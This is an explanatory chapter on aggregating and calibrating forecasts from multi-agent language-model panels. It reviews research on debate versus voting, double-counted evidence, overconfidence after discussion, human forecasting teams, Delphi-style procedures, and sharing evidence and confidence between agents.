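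The agents' separate forecasts remain useful after pooling. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) shows that the joint pattern of several calibrated forecasts can contain useful information that no single expert has. The designer also needs the agents' separate forecasts to refit the sharpening factor when a model, prompt or search tool changes.

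## Why discussion makes agents more certain than they should be

Discussing a decision often makes people more confident in it without improving it. In *Interaction with Others Increases Decision Confidence but Not Decision Quality* (1995), Heath and Gonzalez had people predict sports results, discuss them with someone else, and then make a final prediction alone. The discussions raised confidence but not accuracy. Heath and Gonzalez doubted that people had learned much from each other. They suggested that having to explain a choice leads people to construct reasons for it, which make the choice feel sounder.

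Agents can also become too certain when they read one another's output and then answer again. Some of the causes resemble the causes of overconfidence in people, but the simplest is an arithmetic error.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two agents start from an even prior, hold separate evidence, and give an event probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60. Their odds are 4 and 1.5, so the combined odds are 6, which is a probability of 0.86. If each agent tells the other its forecast, both should move to 0.86 and stay there.

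In a second round, each agent reads that the other now gives 0.86. An agent that treats this as new evidence multiplies its odds by 6 again and reaches odds of 36, or a probability of 0.97. A third round takes the odds to 1,296, or 0.999. Neither agent has learned anything since the first exchange, because each is only getting its own evidence back from the other.

To avoid counting evidence twice, an agent has to know how much of its peer's forecast rests on evidence it has already counted. It can't tell this from the forecast alone, and the evidence is harder to trace in larger groups. If agent A writes to B, B writes to C, and C writes to A, A gets its own evidence back in new words from an agent it never wrote to.

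### A model of how beliefs harden

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, then read one another's answers and reasons and answer again for a set number of rounds. The system then usually takes a majority vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) presents a simple model of this process.

In the model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. An answer's share of the total count is the probability that the agent will give it, and a larger total means the agent holds its belief more firmly. In each round, the agent reads a set of answers, including its own last one, and adds 1 to the matching count for each answer it reads.

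Suppose five agents face a question with two possible answers, and each begins with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.60. Mathematically, the counts define a beta distribution, and for a belief p with a total count of N its standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ (N + 1))

With N = 5, this is 0.20. Every round adds five answers, of which three are right on average:

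| Rounds of debate | Average counts | Expected belief in the right answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 9 and 6 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 12 and 8 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Choi and colleagues prove that whenever an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, its expected belief after the next round of debate is the same as its current belief (a property that makes the process a martingale). In this model, debate makes agents no more likely to be right on average.

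Debate makes agents' beliefs harder to change. Before the debate, reading five wrong answers would lower an agent's belief from 0.60 to 0.30. After three rounds, the same five answers would lower it only to 0.48. This extra firmness isn't justified, because the 15 answers the agent had read weren't 15 separate pieces of evidence. They came from five agents that started with identical beliefs and found nothing new between rounds.

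### Why the votes become correlated

The expected belief is an average over many possible debates, and any one debate can drift away from it. If two of the five first answers are right and three are wrong, every agent's counts become 5 and 5, and its belief becomes 0.50. If all five are right, every agent's belief becomes 0.80. Chance in the first round therefore affects every later vote.

In the example, the agents' shared belief after three rounds varies between debates with a standard deviation of 0.14. Their votes were independent before the debate, but afterwards the correlation between any two votes is 0.14² ÷ 0.24, or about 0.08. Even this small correlation raises the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 15% and lowers their accuracy from 88% to 82%. The majority vote's accuracy falls from 68% to 66%, while each agent's own accuracy stays at 60%.

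Real agents can become correlated faster than this. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* combined four small open models with five prompt styles to make 20 agents, tested them on five sets of questions in several arrangements, and measured the correlation between one agent's being right and another's. For agents with different models and prompts that didn't communicate, the correlation was about 0.35. It was 0.12 higher in a debate where every agent read all the others' answers once, and 0.18 higher in a chain where each agent read the answers of all those before it. By the formula for the effective number of agents, ten agents would be worth 2.4 independent ones without communication, 1.9 after the debate and 1.7 in the chain. Building two agents on the same model added 0.10 to their correlation, slightly less than letting agents read one another's answers did.

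### Debate compared with a simple vote

If debate leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged and makes the votes less independent, a panel should do at least as well by voting on the first answers. Choi and colleagues tested this with five agents on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense, among other subjects. They tried three forms of debate. The table shows the best one for each model:

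| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| The same form, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting beat debate on average, and longer debates did worse than short ones. Debate beat voting on some question sets, including common-sense questions with Qwen. Both models are small and old, but Choi and colleagues also tested a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, on two of the sets, where the best debates did about as well as voting.

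The worst result was in arithmetic. Qwen's majority vote was right on 99% of the problems without debate, but on only 67% after three rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses. A fall that large doesn't fit the model. If debate had only made the agents' votes identical, the panel should have been about as accurate as one agent, which was right 81% of the time. The panel did worse than that, so the agents seem to have talked one another out of right answers.

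Choi and colleagues also tried a rule that froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right. In debates where every agent read all the others' answers, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%. Nobody can use the rule in practice, since it requires knowing the correct answers, and some of the gain must come from freezing lucky guesses. In a usable version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. Accuracy after two rounds rose from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below what the panel got by voting without debate.

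### Yielding to the majority or to the most assertive agent

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) studied debate between agents that differ in ability. It compared the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate in ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small or older models. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on general knowledge and in four on school mathematics. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, but some were large. In the group with one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents, accuracy on general knowledge fell from 40% to 28%.

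Groups sometimes lost accuracy even when most of their agents were the stronger model. With two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points on all three kinds of question. Wynn and colleagues found that agents often gave up correct answers after reading a peer's faulty reasoning. The study's prompt may have encouraged this, because it told agents to use the others' reasoning as advice and asked for "an updated answer".

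*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* counted how often debate turned right answers wrong and wrong answers right. Its hardest case was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. After debate, 26% of the agents that had been right on their own were wrong, and 11% of those that had been wrong were right. Average accuracy still rose by 3 points, because most agents had been wrong at first. Debate was much more useful on school mathematics, where agents lost 6% of the right answers and corrected 55% of the wrong ones. Some of these agents would have changed their answers if they had simply been run again, and the comparison does not separate those changes from the influence of peers.

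These changes make the final vote harder to interpret, because a vote from an agent that has corrected a mistake looks the same as one from an agent that has abandoned the right answer. Average accuracy can hold steady or even improve while the number of votes for an answer becomes a worse predictor of whether it is right.

Agents may also yield to whichever peer sounds most certain. People do this too, often with good reason. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017), a review of research on human decisions, explains that people treat confidence and status as signs of reliability. But confidence can mislead even when nobody means to deceive, because many people judge their own accuracy poorly. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one language model calmly gave a true answer and another gave a false one with confidence and emotion. The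 model judging the exchange often chose the false answer and was highly confident in its choice.

If the most assertive agent is also the most overconfident, a discussion can spread its confidence to the whole panel. Averaging the first-round forecasts instead would limit that agent's influence to its weight in the average.

### Arguing oneself into a position

Agents can become more confident even when nobody agrees with them. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports on 60 policy debates among ten models. Each model argued an assigned side in three speeches and privately stated its estimated chance of winning after each one.

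Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their chances should add up to 100%, and the average over all debaters should be 50%. Instead, the average was 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either side had read the other's case. It rose to 77.7% and finally to 83.3%. In 62% of the debates, both sides ended more than 75% confident of winning.

Differences in ability don't explain the rise in confidence. When each model debated a copy of itself, and the prompt described the opponent as equally capable, average confidence in winning still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. In another version, the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, and average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. About four-fifths of that increase came between the first and second speeches.

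This looks a lot like Heath and Gonzalez's explanation of human overconfidence. Each model had written reasons for its own side throughout the debate, and those reasons were in front of it when it judged its chances. Before each new estimate, it had also read its own latest speech but not its opponent's. A careful debater would have allowed for the reply the other side was about to give.

The models date from early 2025 or before, and include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. They were estimating their chances of winning, which is different from the probability that a claim is true. A model can give itself a high chance of winning while arguing for a claim it rates as unlikely. The result matters most for systems that assign one agent to argue for an answer and another to argue against it. Designers of these systems should not pool the debaters' confidence into the panel's probability.

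### Mistaking agreement for confirmation

Agreement among agents is evidence for their answer if they reached it independently, but after a discussion it may show only that they have read one another's messages. In Nguyen and colleagues' medical experiment, unanimity reached after an exchange was a much weaker sign of a correct answer than unanimity from the start.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, show how completely discussion can remove useful disagreement. They made panels of four agents by slightly altering the weights of a small model, Qwen3-4B, and had each panel debate 300 exam questions for five rounds. In one panel, at least one agent initially had the right answer to 84% of the questions and the majority had it on 72%, but after five rounds both figures were 76%.

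The debate had therefore improved the vote by 4 points, but it had also removed disagreement that a system could have used as a reason to doubt the majority. At the start, a minority had been right on 12% of the questions. By the end, no agent held the right answer on any question the panel still got wrong.

Vote share can overstate or understate accuracy, depending on the kind of question. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* found that vote share was too low when independent agents solved school mathematics problems. There are many ways to get a calculation wrong, so mistaken agents rarely give the same number. If 8 of 20 agents give one answer and the other 12 give 12 different ones, the leading answer has only 40% of the votes but is probably right. In the same paper, vote share was too high when agents answered the misconception questions in a chain, because they tended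 to settle on the same wrong answer.

Averaged over the five sets of questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the vote share was:

| Arrangement | ECE |
|---|---|
| Debate, with one exchange of answers | 14.6% |
| Tree, in which agents read the answers of those below them | 14.8% |
| One central agent reads all the others | 17.6% |
| Independent agents | 18.0% |
| Chain | 19.5% |

Debate had a lower ECE than independent voting, which seems to contradict the idea that discussion harms calibration. This is likely because independent agents' vote shares were often too low. When agents converge, the shares rise, which can bring them closer to the true accuracy even if no agent has better grounds for its answer. The differences between arrangements are also small compared with those between question sets.

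The researchers then trained a calibrator to estimate the panel's accuracy. For each question, it compares how strongly the agents' results correlate after they communicate with how strongly they correlate when the same agents answer independently. It gives less weight to agreement that appears only after communication. Across all five arrangements, the calibrator reduced the average ECE from 18.0% to 5.6%. Ordinary recalibration of the vote share, a simpler method, achieved most of that improvement, reducing ECE to 7.0%. The calibrator's main advantage was that it better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the vote share with or without recalibration.

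On arrangements it wasn't trained on, the calibrator's ECE was still only 6.6%. But it requires the whole panel to answer every question independently as well as discuss it. It also receives a label for each question's benchmark, which may help it more in a test than on a mixed stream of user questions.

Longer discussion can worsen calibration. In *Refine and Align*, Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues (2025) had four small models answer yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A second group of agents then took sides in proportion to the first group's answers. Each agent argued for its side, read one argument for and one against, and gave a final answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.146 after one such exchange and rose to 0.188 with more rounds.

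The paper compares the system's ECE of 0.146 with Gemma 3 4B's 0.375, which makes the exchange look very effective. But Gemma was the worst calibrated of the four models on these questions. The best calibrated, Phi-4-multimodal, had an ECE of 0.134 alone, slightly better than the system's. On a set of school science questions, the system's ECE of 0.270 was better than those of all four models, which ranged from 0.302 to 0.574. One exchange can therefore help, but this study is weak evidence that it works better than choosing a well-calibrated model.

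Pandey and colleagues' design may also have encouraged agents to treat agreement as confirmation. Each agent's prompt included how many others agreed and disagreed with it, along with an instruction to consider the group's consensus when revising its confidence. Over repeated rounds, an agent can become more confident because others agree with it, and its agreement can then make them more confident. The system also calculated its final confidence only from the agents that backed the winning answer, which left out any dissenters' doubts.

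### Newer models may hardly move

Most of these results come from small or older models. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested much newer ones, including three from the GPT-5.6 family and Qwen3.8-27B. Their positions rarely changed. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 multiple-choice questions about political and social opinions, and the prompt for each reply instructed the model to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

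The tone of the instructions greatly affected how much agreement the models reported. They strongly agreed with the previous argument in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, but in only 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet in discussions between two models, a model switched its chosen option in only 4–5% of turns. Qian found that a model's first and last choices were the same in 92–97% of cases.

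For two of the models, Qian could also read the probability of the option they had already chosen. It was close to 100% and barely changed after a peer objected. Qwen3.8-27B did agree less strongly with its earlier reasoning. After a peer objected, its most likely rating of its previous statement often dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree", but it kept the same conclusion.

These models might therefore be less prone to conformity than the ones Wynn and colleagues tested. But the two studies also used different kinds of questions. A model may have no reason to change a political opinion when no answer is correct, yet still accept a peer's plausible mistake on a medical question. Qian's study also can't measure calibration, because its questions have no right answers. A model that never changes its position avoids counting the same evidence twice, but it also fails to learn from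 new evidence.

One finding is that changing the tone of the prompt can raise agents' rate of strong agreement from under 20% to over 70% without changing their positions. So in any panel that asks agents whether they accept one another's arguments, an agent's statement that it strongly agrees is weak confirmation.

### When discussion does help

Choi and colleagues' theorem depends on right and wrong answers being equally persuasive. In their model, an agent adds 1 to its count for each answer it reads, however good or bad the reasoning. Debate can do better if agents find good reasoning more convincing than bad reasoning.

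*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares this theorem with a more favourable one by Hu and colleagues (2025). In Hu and colleagues' model, the agents judge how well each response fits different possible explanations of the problem. If at least one agent starts with a response that fits the true explanation better than any other, reading it makes the others more likely to be right. Under some further conditions, the debate then beats a majority vote on the first answers. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents use one another's responses.

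In tests by Yoa and colleagues, debate sometimes raised a model's score and sometimes lowered it. They compared a vote among seven independent answers with a two-round debate among three agents. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 86.4% with voting and 74.8% with debate. On a harder set, GPT-4.1-mini scored 79.8% alone, 84.7% with voting and 86.4% with debate. Both times, debate generated more than twice as much text as voting. They recommend starting a discussion only when an agent's token probabilities suggest that it is unsure.

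Zhao and colleagues compare the right answers a debate gains with those it loses. It gains one when the group adopts a right answer that only a minority held, or finds one that nobody held at the start. It loses one when the group abandons a right answer that had won the first vote. Suppose the first vote is right on 70% of questions, a minority is right on another 10%, and nobody is right on the remaining 20%. If the group adopts 40% of the minority's right answers, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. Finding the answer to 2% of the questions that everyone got wrong adds another 0.4 points. But overturning just 5% of the right votes subtracts 3.5 points, leaving a net gain of only 0.9. When the first vote is usually right, overturning even a small share of right votes can cancel most of the benefit.

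In their main comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave voting and debate similar budgets. With Qwen3-4B, plain debate averaged 74.8% and voting 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. Both models are small, and debate did not help on every subject. Most of its advantage with Qwen came from a single set of 60 questions about morality, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%.

They also tested directly whether the agents respond to the quality of an argument. They took questions on which the agents had proposed both right and wrong answers, and varied only the messages that one agent read before answering. Even after they removed the stated answers from the peers' arguments, correct reasoning shifted the agent further towards the right answer than incorrect reasoning of the same length. Three short messages in support of the right answer raised accuracy from 33% to 66% on average,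 but a real panel has no way to ensure that the messages its agents read are correct.

Bang and Frith report that open discussion in small groups of people works remarkably well when there is no time pressure, because arguing lets members examine the evidence behind each opinion. People are then generally swayed more by a good argument than by a confident assertion. Agents need the same opportunity, so discussion is more likely to help if they exchange evidence than if they exchange only answers and confidence levels.

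However, when Zhao and colleagues and Yoa and colleagues compared debate with voting, they measured accuracy, and a debate can improve accuracy while making confidence less reliable. In the four-agent panel, the vote's accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, but the disagreement that could have flagged its mistakes disappeared. A system that adopts the better answer after a discussion may therefore still need the first-round forecasts to work out how confident to be in it.

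## Deciding whether and how the agents should confer

A pooling rule uses only the agents' numbers. If one of three agents has found a notice cancelling an event and forecasts 0.001, while the others still forecast 0.70 and 0.80, the mean is 0.50, which is badly wrong. If that agent can show the others the notice, all three should end up near 0.001.

Conferring can also reveal that the agents have understood the question differently. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used panels of language models to repeat earlier surveys of human experts. In a study of ransomware risk, the models' estimates differed systematically from the humans'. The models' written reasons revealed that the question was ambiguous, and the estimates became consistent once Lorenz and Fritz reworded it.

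The designer has to weigh these benefits against the false certainty that discussion can create. The balance depends on what information the agents can offer one another and how they exchange it.

### What human forecasting teams had

The best evidence for conferring comes from people. In the first year of its tournament, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone, some to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some to work in online teams of up to 25. Mellers and colleagues found that team members were the most accurate, followed by those who saw the crowd's numbers. In the second year, the average Brier score of untrained forecasters in the last week of a question was 0.16 in teams and 0.26 alone. (On this version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2, yes-or-no forecasts score twice as high as on the usual one.)

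Teamwork improved resolution in both years. Mellers and colleagues report a gain in calibration only for the second.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined confidence over three years of the project, with 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions:

| Condition | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
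|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Team members were slightly more confident than people who worked alone, but their accuracy rose more than their confidence. Without training, overconfidence fell from 4.3 to 2.8 points, a difference small enough to be chance, but teams and training together made a clear difference.

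These teams had advantages that a bare debate between agents lacks. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, so they had time to look for news and revise their forecasts. They saw their Brier scores and leaderboard rankings. The project taught them to explain their forecasts, criticise one another constructively and insist on good evidence, and it never required them to agree. In a typical multi-agent debate, the agents read the same question, exchange answers a few times and never find out which of them was right.

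The team instructions were extra training, so the experiment can't separate their effect from the effect of talking. It also compared individual forecasters, while the user of a panel sees only the pooled forecast. Pooling combines the knowledge of people who work alone, so teams should have a smaller advantage once forecasts are pooled.

### Which groups gain from talking

In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied groups with much less support. They had 211 teams hold 969 face-to-face discussions about numerical questions, such as distances, historical dates and stock prices. Participants gave an estimate and a confidence level on their own, talked for a few minutes, and then gave a new estimate, with no need to agree. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Silver and Mellers said groups became more confident about 90% of the time, but their average estimate improved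 only about 55–60% of the time.

Discussion was more likely to help groups whose more accurate members were also more confident, a property Silver and colleagues call collective confidence calibration. They explain that groups tend to follow their most confident member, which works well if that member knows the most. The property depends only on how members compare with one another, so a group can have it even if all its members overstate their confidence by the same amount.

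A designer can check for the same property in a panel of agents by taking resolved questions where two agents disagreed and one was right, and counting how often the right one was more confident. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) reports this figure for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on general-knowledge questions. With confidence taken from raw token probabilities, the right agent was more confident in 61% of disagreements before the debate. After one exchange, it was more confident in only 27% of those that remained, so following the more confident agent would have been worse than choosing at random. The agents may have settled the easier disagreements first, leaving cases in which a confident agent held on to a wrong answer.

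*Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration* reports that discussing unrelated problems beforehand made people's ratings of their own competence more accurate, which made it useful to weight their estimates by those ratings. An agent that starts every question with an empty memory can't benefit from such practice, but its developer can use its results on past questions to recalibrate its confidence.

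Once the agents' confidence is reliable, a formula may do as well as a discussion. In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) showed each member of a three-person group a different sequence of red and blue disks, all generated by the same simulated coin. The group had to decide whether the coin was fair or biased. Adding up the members' log-odds was as accurate as the real discussions, while a simple majority vote was less accurate. For example, if one member is 76% sure that the coin is biased and the other two are 51% sure that it is fair, a majority vote would give "fair". The combined odds that it is biased are 3.17 ÷ 1.04², or about 2.9, which is a probability of about 0.75.

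The experiment had only 21 participants, and its task suited the formula perfectly because the sequences were independent and a probability captured everything relevant about each one. Discussion helps more when facts are informative only in combination, as when an event depends on whether two coin tosses differ and each toss is seen by a different agent.

### The Delphi and IDEA procedures

Researchers who collect expert judgments have developed procedures that let people exchange evidence without pressing them to agree. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, works as follows:

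1. Each expert reads the briefing material and privately writes down an estimate, with reasons.
2. A facilitator circulates a summary without names. It covers the points of agreement and disagreement and the reasoning behind unusual estimates.
3. Each expert privately revises the estimate.
4. The facilitator repeats the exchange until the estimates settle, then combines them.

The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", lets the experts talk to one another directly:

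1. Each expert investigates the question and privately gives an initial estimate, usually with a lower and an upper bound.
2. The facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates, and the experts discuss their evidence, their reasons and what the question means.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, usually with a simple average.

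Both procedures begin and end with private estimates, so nobody has to defend a public position, and the initial estimates remain on record. A program can easily act as the facilitator. In Lorenz and Fritz's version of Delphi, five copies of a model take on different expert roles, and another copy summarises their estimates and arguments between rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested calibration by asking panels to estimate how often various AI agents succeed at computer-security tasks. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. But in this test the panels gave one round of estimates without conferring, so the result supports averaging several estimates but doesn't show that Delphi's exchange of feedback helps.

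### A direct test on language models

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether conferring improves the pooled forecast of three agents, using 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. The diverse groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the identical groups, all three agents ran on the same model, and each model handled about a third of the questions.

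For each question, Gemini condensed public comments from Metaculus into three separate pieces of information. Agents in the "shared" conditions saw all three pieces, while those in the "distributed" conditions saw one each. Every agent made a forecast alone, read the other two agents' forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Agents were prompted not to feel obliged to change their forecasts. The group's forecast in each round was the median of the three agents' forecasts.

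| Group and information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse, distributed | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Diverse, shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Identical, distributed | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Identical, shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Conferring lowered the log loss of diverse groups by about 4%. The improvement was statistically significant only when the agents shared all the information, and a standard correction for running four tests would raise the p-value for that result to about 0.07. The Brier scores show the same pattern, falling from 0.162 to 0.153 in the diverse groups with shared information.

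Identical groups gained nothing, even though they also had a second try at forecasting. This helps rule out the explanation that the diverse groups gained because agents forecast better on a second try. Nearly all of the identical groups' deterioration came from the groups of three Geminis, whose log loss rose by about 0.05 in both conditions. This could have been chance, since each model handled fewer than 70 questions per condition.

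Calibration did not clearly change after the exchange. Schneider and Schramm plotted stated probabilities against observed frequencies before and after it, and the curves mostly overlapped. But the test could easily have missed a modest effect. If 202 forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold about 20, and the observed frequency for forecasts of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

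The study reveals little about agents with different evidence because the distributed groups had little of value to share. On their own, agents that saw one or all three pieces of extra information were not significantly more accurate than agents that saw none. Schneider and Schramm suggest that condensing the comments may have removed useful detail.

### Giving agents different evidence on purpose

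*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that experiment had left open, though it did not repeat the experiment itself. Its system, InfoDelphi, runs several copies of one model as agents, all with the same prompt. It gives every agent the half of the retrieved documents that best match the question, and divides the rest so that each agent has some documents no other agent has seen. The agents then exchange arguments, and any document an agent cites becomes available to the others in the next round.

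InfoDelphi's Brier score was 13% better than the strongest competing method's on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and 18% better on 231 questions from the FutureX benchmark. Most of the benefit of deliberation disappeared when every agent received all the documents. Copies of one model can therefore gain from conferring when they have different, useful information to share, even though Schneider and Schramm's identical groups gained nothing.

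The exact split seems to matter little. Li and colleagues model each agent's error as a mixture of one part that comes from the public documents and another that comes from its private ones. If both parts have the same variance and the public share is ρ, the correlation between two agents' errors is

ρ² ÷ (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²)

This rises from 0.16 when the public share is 0.3 to 0.84 when it is 0.7. Yet the system's Brier scores did not differ significantly across that range, probably because discussion spreads the private documents however they were first distributed.

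Part of the system's advantage comes from a correction made after the discussion. InfoDelphi averages the final forecasts, then moves the average towards 0.30, going halfway if it is above 0.30 and a fifth of the way if it is below. An average of 0.70 becomes 0.50. The researchers chose these values using the Polymarket questions themselves, so the FutureX result is the fairer test. The correction fits the expectation that forecasts need less sharpening after a discussion.

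### When to start and when to stop

Conferring on every question can do more harm than conferring selectively. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, tested pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks. They compared a single exchange on every question with an exchange only when the two models' answers differed. The table shows changes in F1, an accuracy measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses, relative to the better model working alone:

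| Task | Exchange on every question | Exchange only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no reading questions | −4.82 | −0.16 |
| Detecting a writer's stance (VAST) | −6.02 | −2.21 |
| Detecting a writer's stance (EZStance) | −8.20 | −0.64 |
| Detecting hate speech | −3.25 | +4.81 |
| College-level exam questions | +4.37 | +3.14 |

In these tests, both models were given the same text. When agents have done separate research, agreement is a poor reason to skip the exchange. Two agents that both moved from an even prior to 0.80 should stay at 0.80 if they read the same report, but move to 0.94 if they read independent reports. The system should therefore check which documents the agents used as well as how far apart their forecasts are.

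One exchange is usually enough. Once the agents have read each other's evidence, another round can only repeat it unless they have searched again. Lin and Hooi note that debates usually converge within two or three rounds and that longer debates may do worse, as they did in Choi and colleagues' tests. Convergence means the agents have stopped changing their minds, which can happen whether or not they are right.

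### Exchanging reasons or numbers

In the two-reports example, an agent that learns only that its colleague said 0.80 can't tell whether to stay at 0.80 or move to 0.94. It could tell if it also saw a list of the documents behind the forecast. Li and colleagues use a result from information theory to show more generally that an agent's revised forecast can't contain more information about the outcome than its own evidence and the messages it receives. A single number conveys very little of what a colleague has read, and it can also anchor the forecast of the agent that receives it. InfoDelphi therefore passes on arguments and documents but withholds every probability and vote.

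The Good Judgment Project's results are consistent with this. Forecasters who saw only the crowd's numbers did better than those who saw nothing from others, and teams that could exchange reasons did better than both, though they also had extra training. Tiwari and colleagues' models likewise contributed less new information after seeing an existing forecast.

Sharing reasons also carries a risk, because a fluent argument can persuade without being right. In their interview, Mellers and Silver suggested that each group member think of at least one reason they might be wrong, hear every member's estimate and reasons, and adjust their own estimate only if they trust those reasons. They had not yet tested this advice. For agents, the request for reasons could go into the prompt while the system keeps the estimates hidden until the final round.

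### Who talks to whom

Letting all the agents talk to one another spreads both evidence and mistakes fastest. One alternative is to split the panel into small groups, let agents talk only within their group, and then pool the groups' forecasts. Suppose nine agents have an error correlation of 0.35 before any contact, close to what *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* measured for varied agents. By the usual formula, they are worth 2.4 independent agents. If all nine talk until they make exactly the same errors, they are worth one. If they talk in three separate groups of three, and each group ends up acting like a single agent, the panel is worth 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.35), or about 1.8.

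This calculation includes only the loss of independence, not any accuracy the agents gain by sharing evidence, which would favour larger groups. It also assumes the worst case, in which members of a group converge completely.

Agents can also confer in one direction. In one of Elahi and colleagues' protocols, when one agent starts out much more confident than the other, only the confident agent presents its case. This did about as well as letting both agents argue every time, but it would be risky for a panel whose most confident agent is often wrong.

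### Mixed models and varied starting answers

Schneider and Schramm's results favour groups of different models, and separate training might help one model notice another's mistake. Li and colleagues' results suggest that giving agents different documents can serve the same purpose. A designer who can use only one model should therefore start by giving its copies different documents.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead varied the answers that opened the debate. They sampled ten answers from one model and started with the five that differed most. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates with at least one correct opening answer from 79% to 91%. The final answers beat a majority vote without debate in 11 of 16 comparisons across two models and eight question sets, some of which overlapped.

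Selecting answers for variety can distort calibration. If eight of the ten samples give one answer and the other two each give a different one, that is useful evidence for the leading answer. But the selection gives the two rare answers a much larger share of the five used to open the debate. The system should therefore calculate its first-round confidence from all ten samples, not from those five.

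### Exchanging confidence

Agents could also tell one another how sure they are, so that each can give more weight to the answers most likely to be right. Zhu and colleagues adapted Choi and colleagues' model of debate to show when this works. In the original model, an agent adds 1 to its count for every answer it reads, and its expected belief stays the same. In the adapted model, it adds the answer's stated confidence instead. They prove that the agent's expected belief in the right answer then rises, as long as right answers tend to come with more confidence than wrong ones.

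Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.60. It then reads three right answers and two wrong ones. If the right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and the wrong ones with 0.5, its counts become 5.4 and 3.0, and its belief rises to 0.64. If the two confidence levels are swapped, its counts become 4.5 and 3.6, and its belief falls to 0.56. As in Silver and colleagues' human groups, whether sharing confidence makes a debate better or worse depends on whether the right or the wrong answers come with more confidence.

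Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to meet this condition, rewarding right answers and well-calibrated confidence during debate. The trained models' debates beat the majority vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, while plain debate did so in only 5. Training for correct answers alone was less effective, so the confidence reward seems to have helped. However, the comparisons measure only accuracy, not whether the final confidence was calibrated.

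Lin and Hooi attached a confidence score to each message without retraining the models. GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, and accuracy generally improved. On general-knowledge questions with Llama, it rose from 78% to 83%. Part of such gains may come from how the system broke ties, since every disagreement between two agents is a tie. The ordinary debate picked an answer at random, while the new version picked the more confident agent's answer. But the agents' own final answers also became more accurate, so sharing confidence scores during the debate probably helped too.

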